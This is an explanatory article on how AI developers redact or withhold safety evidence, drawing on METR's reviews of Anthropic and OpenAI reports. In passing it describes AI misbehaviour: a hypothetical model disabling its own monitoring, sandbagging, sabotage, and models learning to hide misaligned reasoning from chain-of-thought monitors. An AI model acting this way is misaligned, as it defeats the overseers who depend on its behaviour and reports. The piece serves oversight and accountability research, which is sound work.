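# Redaction and selective disclosure of AI safety evidence

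## What AI developers withhold, from whom, and why

Selective disclosure of AI safety evidence is the practice of sharing some of what an AI developer knows about its models' risks and withholding the rest. Its most visible form is redaction, the removal of words, figures or passages from a document that the developer otherwise shares. The developers of the most capable models (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and a few others) run most of the tests on those models and keep the records of what went wrong, so they hold most of the evidence about how dangerous the models are. An overseer is anyone outside a developer's management with a duty or mandate to judge its safety claims, such as an outside evaluator, an auditor, a regulator, a legislature or a board committee. Overseers rely largely on the evidence that developers give them.

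Companies are clearly right to withhold some evidence, such as a transcript in which a model explains how to make a virus spread faster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, calls the general problem the transparency-security trade-off, because openness allows accountability and trust, while secrecy protects against people who would use the information to do harm. Readers may not be able to tell whether a company cut something for safety or to hide a bad result.

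### The documents

The best known of these documents is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now commonly include pre-release test results in these cards, along with basic details of how they trained the model and where it may fall short.

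The evaluation results behind the card consist of scores, test settings and transcripts of what the model did. The public sees little of this material, and outsiders who see some of it usually must accept conditions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sample data from the tests behind an earlier system card. Anthropic also gave written answers to a checklist of assumptions, but METR was unable to publish those answers.

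A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. Each report must set out the threats considered, the evidence about what the models can do, and the protections in place, then assess the overall level of risk and whether the benefits justify it. Leaving out a premise does more damage in a risk report than in a system card, because a risk report draws conclusions from test scores that a system card can simply list. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed these reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

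The policy that requires those reports is a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines such frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted twelve developers that had published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, commits the developer to testing whether a model has crossed one, and states what happens if it has.

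Incident reports record particular failures, such as a theft of data or a model getting out of its test environment. Developers publish some, send some only to a regulator, and keep others inside the company.

### Who sees what

Anthropic's policy specifies in unusual detail who receives which version of its risk reports. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report and share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. When the company commissions a full external review, it may make only those redactions that legal prohibitions require or that protect its legal rights, though it may split the sections among several reviewers. An outside reviewer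 may therefore read passages that most employees cannot. The public receives the most heavily redacted version.

Regulators and legislatures have no fixed place in this order, because their access depends on law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to sending each update of their framework to the AI Office, and California's statute requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within thirty days. These duties cover the framework, but laws differ on whether a regulator may also read the evidence behind a safety claim. A legislature can have the widest authority of any overseer and still start with only the public version, so that it must request anything more.

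It follows that "the company disclosed the result" is an incomplete statement until it names the audience.

### Five ways of withholding

Take an invented case. A developer runs a model forty times in a test where the model could switch off its own monitoring, and it does so in three runs. The developer could keep this from a reader in five ways:

- Marked redaction: the risk report describes the test and prints a black bar over the number of runs.
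- Unmarked omission: the report describes eleven other tests and goes on to its conclusion, with no sign that a twelfth took place.
- Narrowing what is examined: the three runs involved a version used only inside the company, and the developer invites the evaluator to test only the version on sale.
- Delay: the developer publishes the result in full, four months after it released the model.
- Control over the evaluator's text: the evaluator finds the three runs itself, and its contract lets the developer strike out the paragraph.

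When a developer marks a redaction, readers at least know where to direct their questions. Anthropic promises in its policy to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version of a risk report and to try to give a brief reason. Readers still have to trust that every redaction is marked, so METR vouched in its 2025 review that the public text showed each one in its place.

Readers can often spot narrow scope if they look for it. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* noted that many safety policies, and much outside testing, focused on the period before public release. That focus can miss the risks of a model that a company is already using internally. Anthropic's current policy brings some internal models into its risk reports. Delayed evidence eventually comes out, but perhaps after the decision it should have informed. Companies can also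 control the text of outside reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledged that earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval.

Unmarked omission is the hardest of the five to detect, since it leaves no gap. If a system card does not mention a test, the developer may never have run it, found nothing of interest, or disliked the result, and the card reads the same in each case. An outsider can tell these apart only by seeing the original, hearing from someone who has, or repeating the test on the same model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on how to improve system cards, found that the published cards it examined did not mention security or safety incidents fixed in the current release. This does not show that there were no incidents. Deleting a sentence and closing up the text around it,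 without marking the redaction, has the same effect.

Safety frameworks are one of the few places where selective disclosure can be measured, because the old and new versions are usually both public. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision. On a strict count, a reader of the account would not have learned about 64% of the material changes. The figure was 30% on a lenient count, which credits an account for naming a commitment or its general class even if it omits the direction or substance of the change. The exact figures deserve some caution because a language model did the first round of coding, Zhu adjudicated only about a third of the rows, and there was no second human coder. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text at the same web address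 or under the same version label. Outsiders cannot calculate a similar rate for evaluation results, because there is normally no public earlier version to compare.

### The reasons for withholding

Anthropic's policy lists four grounds for redacting a risk report (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) and allows for others. A finer division into seven grounds is useful, and each ground may justify withholding information only from the public or also from a cleared overseer, someone whom the developer or a government has vetted and who has a duty of secrecy.

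The strongest reason to withhold safety evidence from the public is that attackers could misuse it. Test transcripts can contain working instructions for a weapon or a cyberattack. But an evaluator who has to decide whether the instructions work must read them. A legislator has less need to read them, and can work from a reliable account of how much help the model gives and how sure the testers are. The risk of misuse can therefore justify giving a cleared overseer less detail, but it doesn't justify hiding the finding.

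Developers disclose their own security measures in much the same way. In October 2024 Anthropic described its planned defences only in outline, so as not to weaken them. The outline mentioned decoys to catch intruders, including fake copies of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Disclosing that decoys exist does little harm, but intruders could avoid them if their locations were published. Anyone responsible for judging whether the defences are adequate needs much more detail than the outline gives.

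The usual objection to giving more people access is that each additional reader could leak secrets, which is a good reason for precautions but a poor reason to refuse access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models from it in March and used up its credits, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, and it treated both incidents as near-misses. To limit leaks, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's output. A developer can also limit the risk by having the overseer read on its premises. Anthropic would suffer much of the harm from a leak, but its policy states that it would not redact a report for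 external reviewers merely because the material is sensitive or to reduce the risk of a leak.

Trade secrets include training methods and the amount of computing power behind a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites commercial sensitivity and usefulness to malicious actors as reasons the company cannot publish everything, and offers evaluators deep access instead. The concern about trade secrets is stronger when one evaluator works with several rivals at once, as METR does. Separate teams and secrecy agreements address most of this concern, but METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information, so some of what they learn will never reach the public.

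A related worry is that disclosure helps rivals go faster, which would be bad for everyone if the race itself is dangerous. The developer of Auto-GPT, a program that made a language model pursue goals by itself, credited the idea to a description of safety tests in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4. The evaluator that had run those tests described this in *Managing risks of our own work* and, in response, removed full transcripts and the more detailed accounts of what its agents did well and badly from its own report. It withheld these details from the public but invited researchers who work on safety evaluations to ask for more. Such deletions also protect a developer's lead, and outsiders have trouble telling whether safety or competition motivated them.

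Privacy seldom conflicts seriously with disclosure. A developer can replace the names of users and employees without changing the substance of the evidence. An overseer who needs to know someone's identity, for instance to investigate misconduct, can ask for it in confidence.

National security differs from other reasons for withholding evidence because the developer may have no right to share the material, even if it wants to. An evaluator without the right clearance cannot receive classified information, however trustworthy the evaluator is. The remedy is to find an overseer who can lawfully see it, such as a government body with that clearance.

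AI developers also withhold safety evidence for two distinct legal reasons. A statute, export rule or contract with a third party may forbid disclosure, sometimes even to overseers. Or a developer may fear that a frank statement about danger will be used in a lawsuit. That fear is understandable, and staff would write fewer candid memos if every one ended up in court. But overseers often most need the statements that create liability, and a confidential channel is the sensible way to share them.

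### Materiality, and who judges it

Information is material if it is likely enough to change a competent overseer's conclusion or decision that leaving it out would mislead. In the invented case, the three runs are clearly material to a report that claims the model never interferes with its monitoring. If the report admits that the model sometimes does, and argues that a second monitor catches it, the exact number may matter little, and whether the second monitor caught those three runs matters a great deal. Materiality thus depends on the claim as well as on the fact. (Securities law, medicines law and the new AI statutes each draw the line in their own way.)

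Information can be material to a safety assessment and still be appropriate to withhold from the public. METR had read the passages Anthropic redacted, so it could judge both whether they mattered to its assessment and whether Anthropic should have withheld them. In 2025, it concluded that a few of the redactions were material but appropriate. These concerned the growth in computing power between models and the differences between two versions.

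Anthropic's policy contains a written test close to the plain definition. A risk report counts as "significantly redacted" if the cuts remove information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important", to the point where a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with the conclusions. If such a report also covers a model able to automate AI research to a very high degree, the company must obtain a full external review. The responsible officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust decides whether a report meets the test, and a decision by any one of them is enough. Employees who read the full text can object, and the trust can also ask for a review on its own initiative. Still, most of the people who apply the test have a stake in the company, and their decision helps determine whether an external review is required.

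Only someone who has read a withheld passage can judge whether it would change an overseer's mind. Most of those readers work for the developer, whose release date, revenue and reputation depend on the answer, and better wording will not remove this central conflict.

Disclosure can be one-sided without anyone being dishonest. Zhu considers two explanations for unannounced changes to frameworks. In the first, the people who write the changelog know only about the changes they intended, so they should omit favourable and unfavourable changes at similar rates. In the second, an organisation keeps up a formal appearance that no longer matches its conduct, so unfavourable changes should be harder to see. In Zhu's data, developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. This difference fits the second explanation better, but it cannot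 establish intent.

An outsider who has not read the missing material is in no position to rule on whether it was material. The circumstances of the withholding are easier to find out, and four questions cover most of them:

1. Who chose what to withhold? It might be the team whose claim is at stake, the company's lawyers, the evaluator or a public authority.
2. Who saw the original? An evaluator who has compared the two versions can vouch for the cuts, and one who received only the edited version cannot.
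3. Who could overrule the choice? An overseer may read every word and have no power to restore a line.
4. What trace did the withholding leave? There may be a black bar, a public statement by an evaluator, a confidential log that a regulator can inspect, or nothing at all.

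## Outside review of redactions in Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to 2026

Between August and October 2025, METR read both the complete version of an Anthropic risk report and a version without the passages Anthropic planned to withhold, then publicly gave its opinion of the redactions. Outsiders rarely get such an opinion from someone who has read the redacted passages.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* to practise a kind of assessment that Anthropic's safety framework might later require. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning the training data of its successors. The report looked mainly at Claude Opus 4, then one of the company's most capable models. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully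 negligible, and METR agreed that the risk was low.

### The four criteria

On 20 August Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft with the proposed redactions and the text that would replace them. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also received a review of the report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and the evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 fell short of one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions on scope, justification, balance and materiality, and to comment on them publicly without revealing anything confidential.

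METR found Anthropic's redactions fairly small. They covered technical details of how the company filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had progressed.

METR had to say whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for the redactions. Anthropic gave two, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that everything removed fell under them. The balancing test weighed the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. METR's overall impression was that publishing the missing details would in each case have done little for transparency or safety, or would have made things worse, but it did not go through the redactions one by one.

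The materiality criterion is oddly worded. It asks whether any redaction is material to the reviewer's *disagreements* with the report, but the redactions that METR singled out as material supported its agreement. One was an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" behind Opus 4, meaning the computation that a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 was unlikely to have dramatic new abilities if it was only a moderate step up from earlier models. If a reviewer accepts such a claim solely because of a withheld number, there is no disagreement, so the criterion doesn't cover that number. METR sensibly answered the broader question of whether redactions were material to its conclusions, but Anthropic has kept the narrower wording in its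 current policy.

METR thought these two redactions were appropriate but recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted material. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had shared with METR an estimate of the scale-up and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. The public report did not include the estimate itself, and METR could not directly verify it.

### The assurance checklist

Comparing two versions of a text cannot reveal a fact missing from both, so early in the review METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist. The checklist contained assumptions about the model that METR expected its analysis to depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer.

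METR's list included some specific statements for Anthropic to confirm. One was that no training had quietly reduced the abilities that Anthropic's thresholds measure. Another was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and that monitoring good enough to catch this had been running. A broader item was that Anthropic knew of nothing else, unshared with METR, that researchers would consider essential for judging how capable the model might be of dangerous autonomous action. This item makes omissions harder to excuse, because a developer that confirms it while withholding such information has made a false statement.

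The checklist led to at least one correction. Several items concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, and training that penalises a model for writing them down may teach it to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The company revised parts of the risk report and later published information on the subject in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

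METR published the checklist but not the answers, nor whether Anthropic had confirmed each item. It stated only that it was currently unable to publish them. The two organisations had a mutual non-disclosure agreement, and full answers to several items would have described training methods, which Anthropic had also redacted from the report. Readers therefore know what METR asked, and can mostly infer the answers only from METR's conclusions. (METR did disclose that, by Anthropic's account, there had been some training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning, and used this to argue that the report was overconfident.)

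METR tried to check the answers with people who had not written them. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the responses, and got permission to interview staff who had not yet seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers, and METR could then contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very little evidence.

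The drafts changed as METR and Anthropic talked. An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR called an issue significant if it cast meaningful doubt on a claim without threatening the report's key conclusion. Some of the remaining issues were new, and Anthropic had settled others in conversation, so the drop is not a count of the problems Anthropic fixed. The main remaining disagreement was over whether Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing it down where a monitor could see it. The revisions surely improved the risk report, but the public has only a count of the earlier issues, without a list of them.

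### The reviews of March, May and October 2026

METR fixed that last problem the next time, with the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed both the draft of 11 February 2026 and the revised draft of 3 March, and published both reviews. METR advised readers to prefer the review of the February draft, because it covered the report as METR first received it. The later document, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, listed everything METR had dropped after the revision: two significant issues, six minor ones, and one already resolved in private correspondence.

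Anthropic redacted five passages from the Opus 4.6 report and flagged each in a footnote. It labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted those labels, though it noted that one passage was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth redaction to "public safety reasons", but METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons". Public readers have to judge a redaction mostly by its label, and "public safety" alone omits the company's interest in protecting its own operations. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them with little harm to itself.

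More of the interesting evidence lay outside the five passages. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment but did not appear in the risk report. Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward, for any that might encourage power-seeking. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that a basic human check had found those no more worrying than the rest. It also disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR published both disclosures. However, the four criteria apply to redactions, which these omissions were not, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out each piece of information it had shared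 only in correspondence.

Anthropic's risk report also gave only the final result of a staff survey, in which none of 16 employees believed the model could, with better tooling, stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the model's system card, three of the 16 had at first called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them. Both documents were public, so a reader could have found the discrepancy by comparing them.

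Differences between model generations, which had led to the material redactions of 2025, were again an issue. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that dangerous new goals were very unlikely. METR, which had seen private information about the changes in scale and training, replied that they might well be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. Both positions were published without the figures behind them. When Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, METR also rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about these changes. METR reported this as the only redaction and stated that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail.

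METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks of use were a good reason for a reviewer to be more confident in March, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

In May 2026 METR gave a harsher review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and had miscounted one missing response as a negative one. METR also objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and thought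 Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR also wrote an updated review to cover the changes that Anthropic planned to make. In that review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. A review confined to redactions would have missed these problems because they were in the text that Anthropic was willing to publish.

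The review of 20 October 2026 was more limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and did not have the wider access that the company had by then promised to embedded evaluators. They included a redaction summary statement, a public note in which an evaluator tells readers whether anyone cut its text and whether its conclusions depend on what is missing. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it entirely, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not change its conclusions.

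Even an unused veto matters, because a reviewer may write more gently when it knows that the company under review can stop publication. Readers have only METR's word that this did not happen. In March, METR said it wanted to limit such arrangements to redaction, with no general veto. When METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, its note mentioned a right to redact non-public information but no veto.

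### What Anthropic's policy now requires

Anthropic has written the four criteria of 2025 into its scaling policy, and any full external review must cover them. But significant redaction makes a full review compulsory only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress has doubled in pace and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. GovAI calls this a very high bar. If no model in a risk report meets it, Anthropic could redact most of the report without triggering the requirement.

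Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request a review, with no such threshold, and Anthropic has also given it the power to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic says it wants outside review to become normal practice, but this is an aspiration, whereas a request from the trust would oblige the company to act.

The terms of a full review are fairly generous to the reviewer. Anthropic must send out the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and will ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers may publish anything, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they don't disclose confidential information. That is more freedom than METR had in October, when Anthropic held a veto. However, the outside review will normally begin only after the chief executive and the responsible officer have approved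 the report. Anthropic says only that it will try to work towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust conduct theirs.

### Whether a developer could game the process

METR acknowledged the main weakness of its 2025 review, which was that it had assumed Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith. METR also said its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

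A developer could deceive an outside reviewer in several ways. The crudest is to lie on the checklist. A subtler way is to avoid looking for problems, because several items cover only problems the developer knows about, and a company that has not looked can truthfully answer no. The developer could also leave an awkward result out of the unredacted original, so that comparing the two versions would not reveal it. In the episode over training pressure, Anthropic's first answer was wrong, apparently by mistake, and METR learned this because Anthropic checked again and reported what it found. This is worrying because a developer that meant to deceive would have stood by its first answer.

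The best reply is that marked redactions are still better than unmarked edits, because they limit what is hidden to places readers can see. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, and readers could see where each one fell and read the reason given for it. If a claim has no redaction near it, readers can take the published argument for it as everything the company wrote. And if a reviewer has compared the versions, the developer cannot delete an inconvenient paragraph without marking it unless the reviewer misses the deletion or goes along with it.

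But the bound applies only to the text of the report, and the company knows much that it never writes there. The bound did not cover the failed scans of March. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was moderately reassured by the 186-page August 2026 report, but he assumed that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which nobody can check by looking at the redactions.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules for a full review exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company, or with a relative, partner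 or housemate there, but they would allow friendships and shared offices.

The May review counts against the charge that METR simply approves what it reads. Still, METR endorsed Anthropic's overall conclusion in October 2025, in March and in May, so those reviews don't show how Anthropic would respond to a reviewer who concluded that the risk was high. The part of the objection about METR's authority is harder to answer, because METR can recommend, as it did in 2025, that Anthropic summarise what it has cut, but it cannot make the company do so.

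The remaining safeguard is the employees who read the unredacted report. Many of them presumably know the experiments at first hand, and Anthropic promises channels for anonymous complaints and protection from retaliation. To falsify the original, the company would have to deceive these employees or count on their silence. In 2025 METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks, which METR had no independent way to confirm.

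## Developers' control over what evaluators publish: GPT-5, gpt-oss and a four-company pilot

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports dealt mostly with cuts Anthropic made to its own text, but developers can also cut what evaluators write. An evaluator that tests a model before release normally signs a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement may give the developer a right of publication review, which lets it read the evaluator's report in advance and require changes. Some agreements also let the developer block publication.

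An evaluator can avoid developers' control over what it publishes by testing only models that anyone can download. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on twelve of them. It produced the other three without the developer's involvement, all on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and presumably nobody had a right to change what it wrote. But METR could start that work only after the models were public, and it had no access to the developers' unpublished information.

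### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. A tester may publish its research if the use is non-commercial, if the text discloses no confidential information, and if OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released, and anything the tester created or discovered by using one. Releasing the model lifts that restriction, but the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots. If a tester finds something alarming in an early version and OpenAI releases a later one, the finding may therefore stay confidential. One excerpt even makes the terms of the agreement confidential. (OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a particular tester's contract may differ.)

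OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking accuracy is sensible, because an evaluator with two weeks of access can easily misunderstand a company's systems. But a developer would also most naturally contest a bad result by disputing its accuracy, and the excerpts provide no way to settle such a dispute.

OpenAI gave more detail in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks. Evaluators who independently test a released model may publish without approval, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release. OpenAI shows evaluators any summary of their work that it plans to publish, and makes the final decision on what goes into its system cards. It therefore controls both of the usual ways the public learns of a pre-release finding, the evaluator's own publication and the system card.

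### The GPT-5 evaluation

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day the model came out. OpenAI had given METR unusually good access. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that this access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than those of past models. As part of the access, OpenAI provided answers to an assurance checklist, which METR also used with Anthropic later in August. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading.

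OpenAI then reviewed the text. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed what came out of it in a comment on the forum LessWrong:

- further details and specific wording from the assurance checklist
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

Sato said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a document of this kind, which METR had not intended as formal oversight.

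There is no reason to doubt him, but each deletion made METR's conclusions harder for anyone else to check. The reasoning extracts are the clearest case. OpenAI says that reading a model's reasoning may be the only way to notice that it is scheming or underperforming on purpose. Readers can better judge whether METR interpreted the model fairly from a long extract, because a short one mostly shows what METR thought important. The deleted context about the interim report might have helped readers work out what OpenAI knew six days before it released the model.

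The exact wording of the checklist matters because a summary can obscure a qualification. METR's November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, summarised OpenAI's assurances in a table. One was that there had been "no direct training pressure" on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI chose the word "direct", or whether METR had also asked about indirect pressure. Elsewhere in the table, METR wrote only that OpenAI had shared confidential information related to its assumptions. METR believed its summaries were accurate but had not independently verified the assurances.

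METR disclosed in the same report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. This was a slightly odd job for a communications team, whose usual concern is the company's reputation. By METR's account, OpenAI kept to the understanding, but it could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight that the public could rely on.

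Publication review also leaves less time for an evaluation. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing, and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary draft two days later and published on 19 November.

### The gpt-oss review and the deleted comparison

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and retrain it. Before releasing it, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it by training versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. It wanted to know whether any version would reach "High", a danger threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI asked METR to review the method. METR could recommend only better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities or additional tests, and OpenAI had to be able to carry out any recommendation within 14 business days.

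METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent, including one that OpenAI should state clear criteria for classifying a model as High. The criteria mattered because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the next model's classification might well depend on the fourth. OpenAI replied that it reached such decisions through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. METR therefore counted this recommendation as only partially addressed. It counted the other five urgent ones as implemented.

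METR had seen an early draft of OpenAI's paper on these experiments. In its review, METR originally mentioned differences between that draft and the published version when discussing how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential. METR complied, and disclosed in a footnote that it had made one material edit, what the edit concerned, and that its conclusions had not changed.

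A change between drafts can be evidence because it may show how the authors responded to a result. This matters most for thresholds. Pre-registering a threshold means fixing it before running the test, so that nobody can move it to suit the outcome. For example, a company's draft might say that a model is High if it beats experts on all four tests. If the model then beat them on all four, and the published paper said that the company weighs the evidence as a whole, someone who read only that paper would think the company was using judgement. They wouldn't know to ask why it had dropped a rule its model had just met.

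METR has not said what differed between OpenAI's two versions, so we can't assume that anything like this happened with gpt-oss. Most changes between drafts are innocent. Authors correct mistakes and take advice, and OpenAI had brought in METR to suggest changes. OpenAI also has a fair reason for keeping drafts private. If evaluators could publish every difference, developers would have their lawyers polish drafts before sharing them, and evaluators would lose the chance to influence the work early.

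That is a good argument against publishing whole drafts, but a much weaker one against letting an evaluator report that a specific safety criterion changed, which it could do without quoting the draft. Anthropic later allowed more than this with the two drafts of its Opus 4.6 report.

Because of METR's footnote, readers of the gpt-oss review at least know to ask OpenAI about the thresholds.

### How the four-company pilot worked

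METR's early 2026 pilot gave companies much less control over the text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report about all four.

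No company had the right to approve that public report. METR sent the participants a draft one week before planned publication and told them it was giving notice, not asking for permission. It made minor corrections in response to their comments and added some information. A company could therefore keep a fact out of the report, but it had no right to remove the judgement that METR had based on that fact.

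METR (2025) had already judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria. In the pilot, METR applied the same idea to its own text, putting a redaction summary statement at the top so that readers could know whether missing facts mattered. According to the statement, companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report explicitly noted it. The practice became firmer with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had an agreed right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed.

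In the pilot, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Its summary statement therefore doesn't imply that companies removed little. Companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR neither noted these individually nor qualified the statement because of them. Companies could also choose to have facts about themselves anonymised.

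The problem with this rule is that details an evaluator didn't need for its conclusion can still matter to readers deciding whether to believe it. METR had read the missing details and would have reached the same conclusion without them. A sceptical reader has only the published part of the argument, and every detail that supports a claim gives that reader another way to test it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, makes a similar point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants outsiders to see enough evidence to form their own opinions on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, she argues, nobody can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly ones. She adds that rival developers learn about each other's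 safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult. One company's redactions may therefore remove details that another company needs.

### Silent exit

METR also let each company leave the pilot for any reason, without public mention, until the company approved the use of its first piece of non-public information. A company could therefore give METR access, read METR's findings, and withdraw.

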